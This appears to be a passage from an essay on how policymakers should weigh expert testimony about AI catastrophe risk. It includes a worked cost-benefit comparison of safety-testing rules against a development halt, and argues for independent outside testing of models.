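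Specialists should hardly change an estimate that rests on evidence they have examined, but nobody is a specialist in the whole subject. A researcher who looks inside neural networks for signs of deception may know a great deal about Carlsmith's third premise but have picked up views about company incentives or the pace of progress from friends. The researcher should react as a layperson would on those topics. Specialists who belong to the network also have Klement's reason to recheck their own work, ideally with help from someone eager to find mistakes in it.

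A change in the estimate matters to policymakers only if it changes their decision. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm, and a rule requiring safety tests would do 1 unit of harm and remove a quarter of the risk. The rule is worthwhile if the risk is above 4 per cent, because 0.04 × 0.25 × 100 is 1. A long halt to AI development that does 10 units of harm and removes half the risk is worthwhile only above 20 per cent. At 24 per cent, both measures are worthwhile. At 13.6 or 9.5 per cent, the testing rule is still easily worthwhile, but the halt is not. Many people would say that extinction is far worse than 100 units, which would lower both thresholds, but the case for the halt would still depend more on testimony that the scandals might weaken.

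A policymaker also appoints people, and their character matters in its own right. In the textbook that *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* discusses, Ralph Johnson and Tony Blair say that attacking the person is clearly legitimate when the person is a candidate or when an argument appeals to their expert opinion. A record of ignoring complaints about a donor is a good reason not to put someone in charge of hearing complaints about AI companies, even if their forecasts are excellent.

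Unlike most readers, policymakers can improve the evidence as well as weigh it. They can require companies to let outside testers examine their strongest models and to publish enough for others to repeat the tests. They can also pay for assessments by competent people with no ties to the companies or the Berkeley network.
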